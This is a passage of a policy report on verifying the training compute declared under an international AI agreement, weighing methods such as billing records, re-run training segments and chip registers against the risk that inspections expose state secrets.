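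| Cloud billing records | At most 2.0 × 10^26 in 16-bit, or 4.0 × 10^26 in 8-bit | Upper limit | Usable now |
| Re-running 30 segments | Recorded training produced the model | Confirms the recorded work | Pilots under way |
| Account of all chip-hours | At most another 1.5 × 10^25 at the site, in 16-bit | Upper limit | Inspectors can count chips now, but verifying the entries needs more research |
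| Signed counts from the chips | Total operations performed | Would confirm the figure | Not available |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | A possible warning | Can contradict, rarely confirm | Usable now |

If the other state had access to the site and a trusted cluster for re-running training, it could become fairly confident that the recorded training took about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. With today's records alone, it could establish only that the run used less than 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, and it would need to know the number format to do that.

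These checks would not establish whether the laboratory had generated synthetic data on chips elsewhere or continued training a copy of the model at an undeclared site. Either would take only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 H100s could perform in about two months. Requiring developers to record where their data came from would help detect the first, while detecting the second depends on the chip register and intelligence gathering.

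Most of the methods that could confirm the declared figure are among the least mature. Ansari finds the same mismatch in the methods he surveys, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the methods based on chips, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a data centre, count its chips and install cameras do not need chips that report their own location.

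### Assurance and secrecy

Daley worries about such access because the records that would confirm the example run would also show how the laboratory organises its training, how reliable its chips are and which sites do military work. Even a series of totals alone could reveal how often it runs experiments. A rival could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, or store them until better AI systems could extract more.

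Daley argues that this creates a feedback loop:

1. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict what inspectors receive.
2. The restrictions leave the other state uncertain about compliance.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks need more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Better analysis helps inspectors find violations, but it also makes any data they collect more revealing. Better monitoring can therefore make it harder for the two governments to agree.

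A recent example of the third step comes from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who in September rejected AI commitments by China on the ground that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His statement is a fair description of a search for secret sites, but it is too sweeping for a declared run at a site that inspectors can enter.

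Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means separating the answer about compliance from everything else and letting the inspected state check what left the site. Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem. To check a warhead without learning its design, they compare it with one known to be genuine. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a system in which an encrypting mask of unknown composition distorts the measurements, so inspectors can see whether the two objects match but can't work out what is inside.

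Several designs for AI follow this principle. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that combines special-purpose verification hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked and that can process private data without revealing it. The audit design in *If you can't trust then verify* lets the operator calculate the hash of each outgoing file itself to confirm that the inspector has not smuggled anything out. The inspector still chooses which outputs to audit, so the operator can't steer the check towards honest examples.

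These designs could greatly reduce what one inspection reveals. If the secretariat reported only whether the example run was below 10^26 FLOP, the rival would learn one yes-or-no answer instead of seeing 78 days of logs. But nobody has shown that the designs would work across a whole treaty against a determined state. Daley notes that recent research on minimal disclosure measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, which is a much narrower test. If the answer were "no", the rival would immediately want the details, so the parties would have to agree in advance on what further access a "no" or an inconclusive result allowed.

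Shih and colleagues offer a different way to ease the problem, which is to treat oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Among the methods described here, inspections and whistleblowers fit most naturally under oversight, hashes and re-running under proof, and chip registers, taps and meters under infrastructure. A state that refuses to let inspectors near its training code could accept closer control of its chips instead, which would still give the other state some assurance. Daley's objection would also apply here, because every additional source gives a rival more data to combine. Mixing approaches reduces the risk of spying only if each part replaces more intrusive access instead of adding to it.

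Shih and colleagues also call for research and development that both countries trust, which would address the fear of hidden flaws in the other side's equipment. This fits Daley's proposal that both sides test what each system detects and leaks before negotiating positions harden. He points out that scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, and that there will not be that much time for AI. The two countries could begin a short joint trial without a treaty, using a few racks of chips and a model that neither needs to keep secret.
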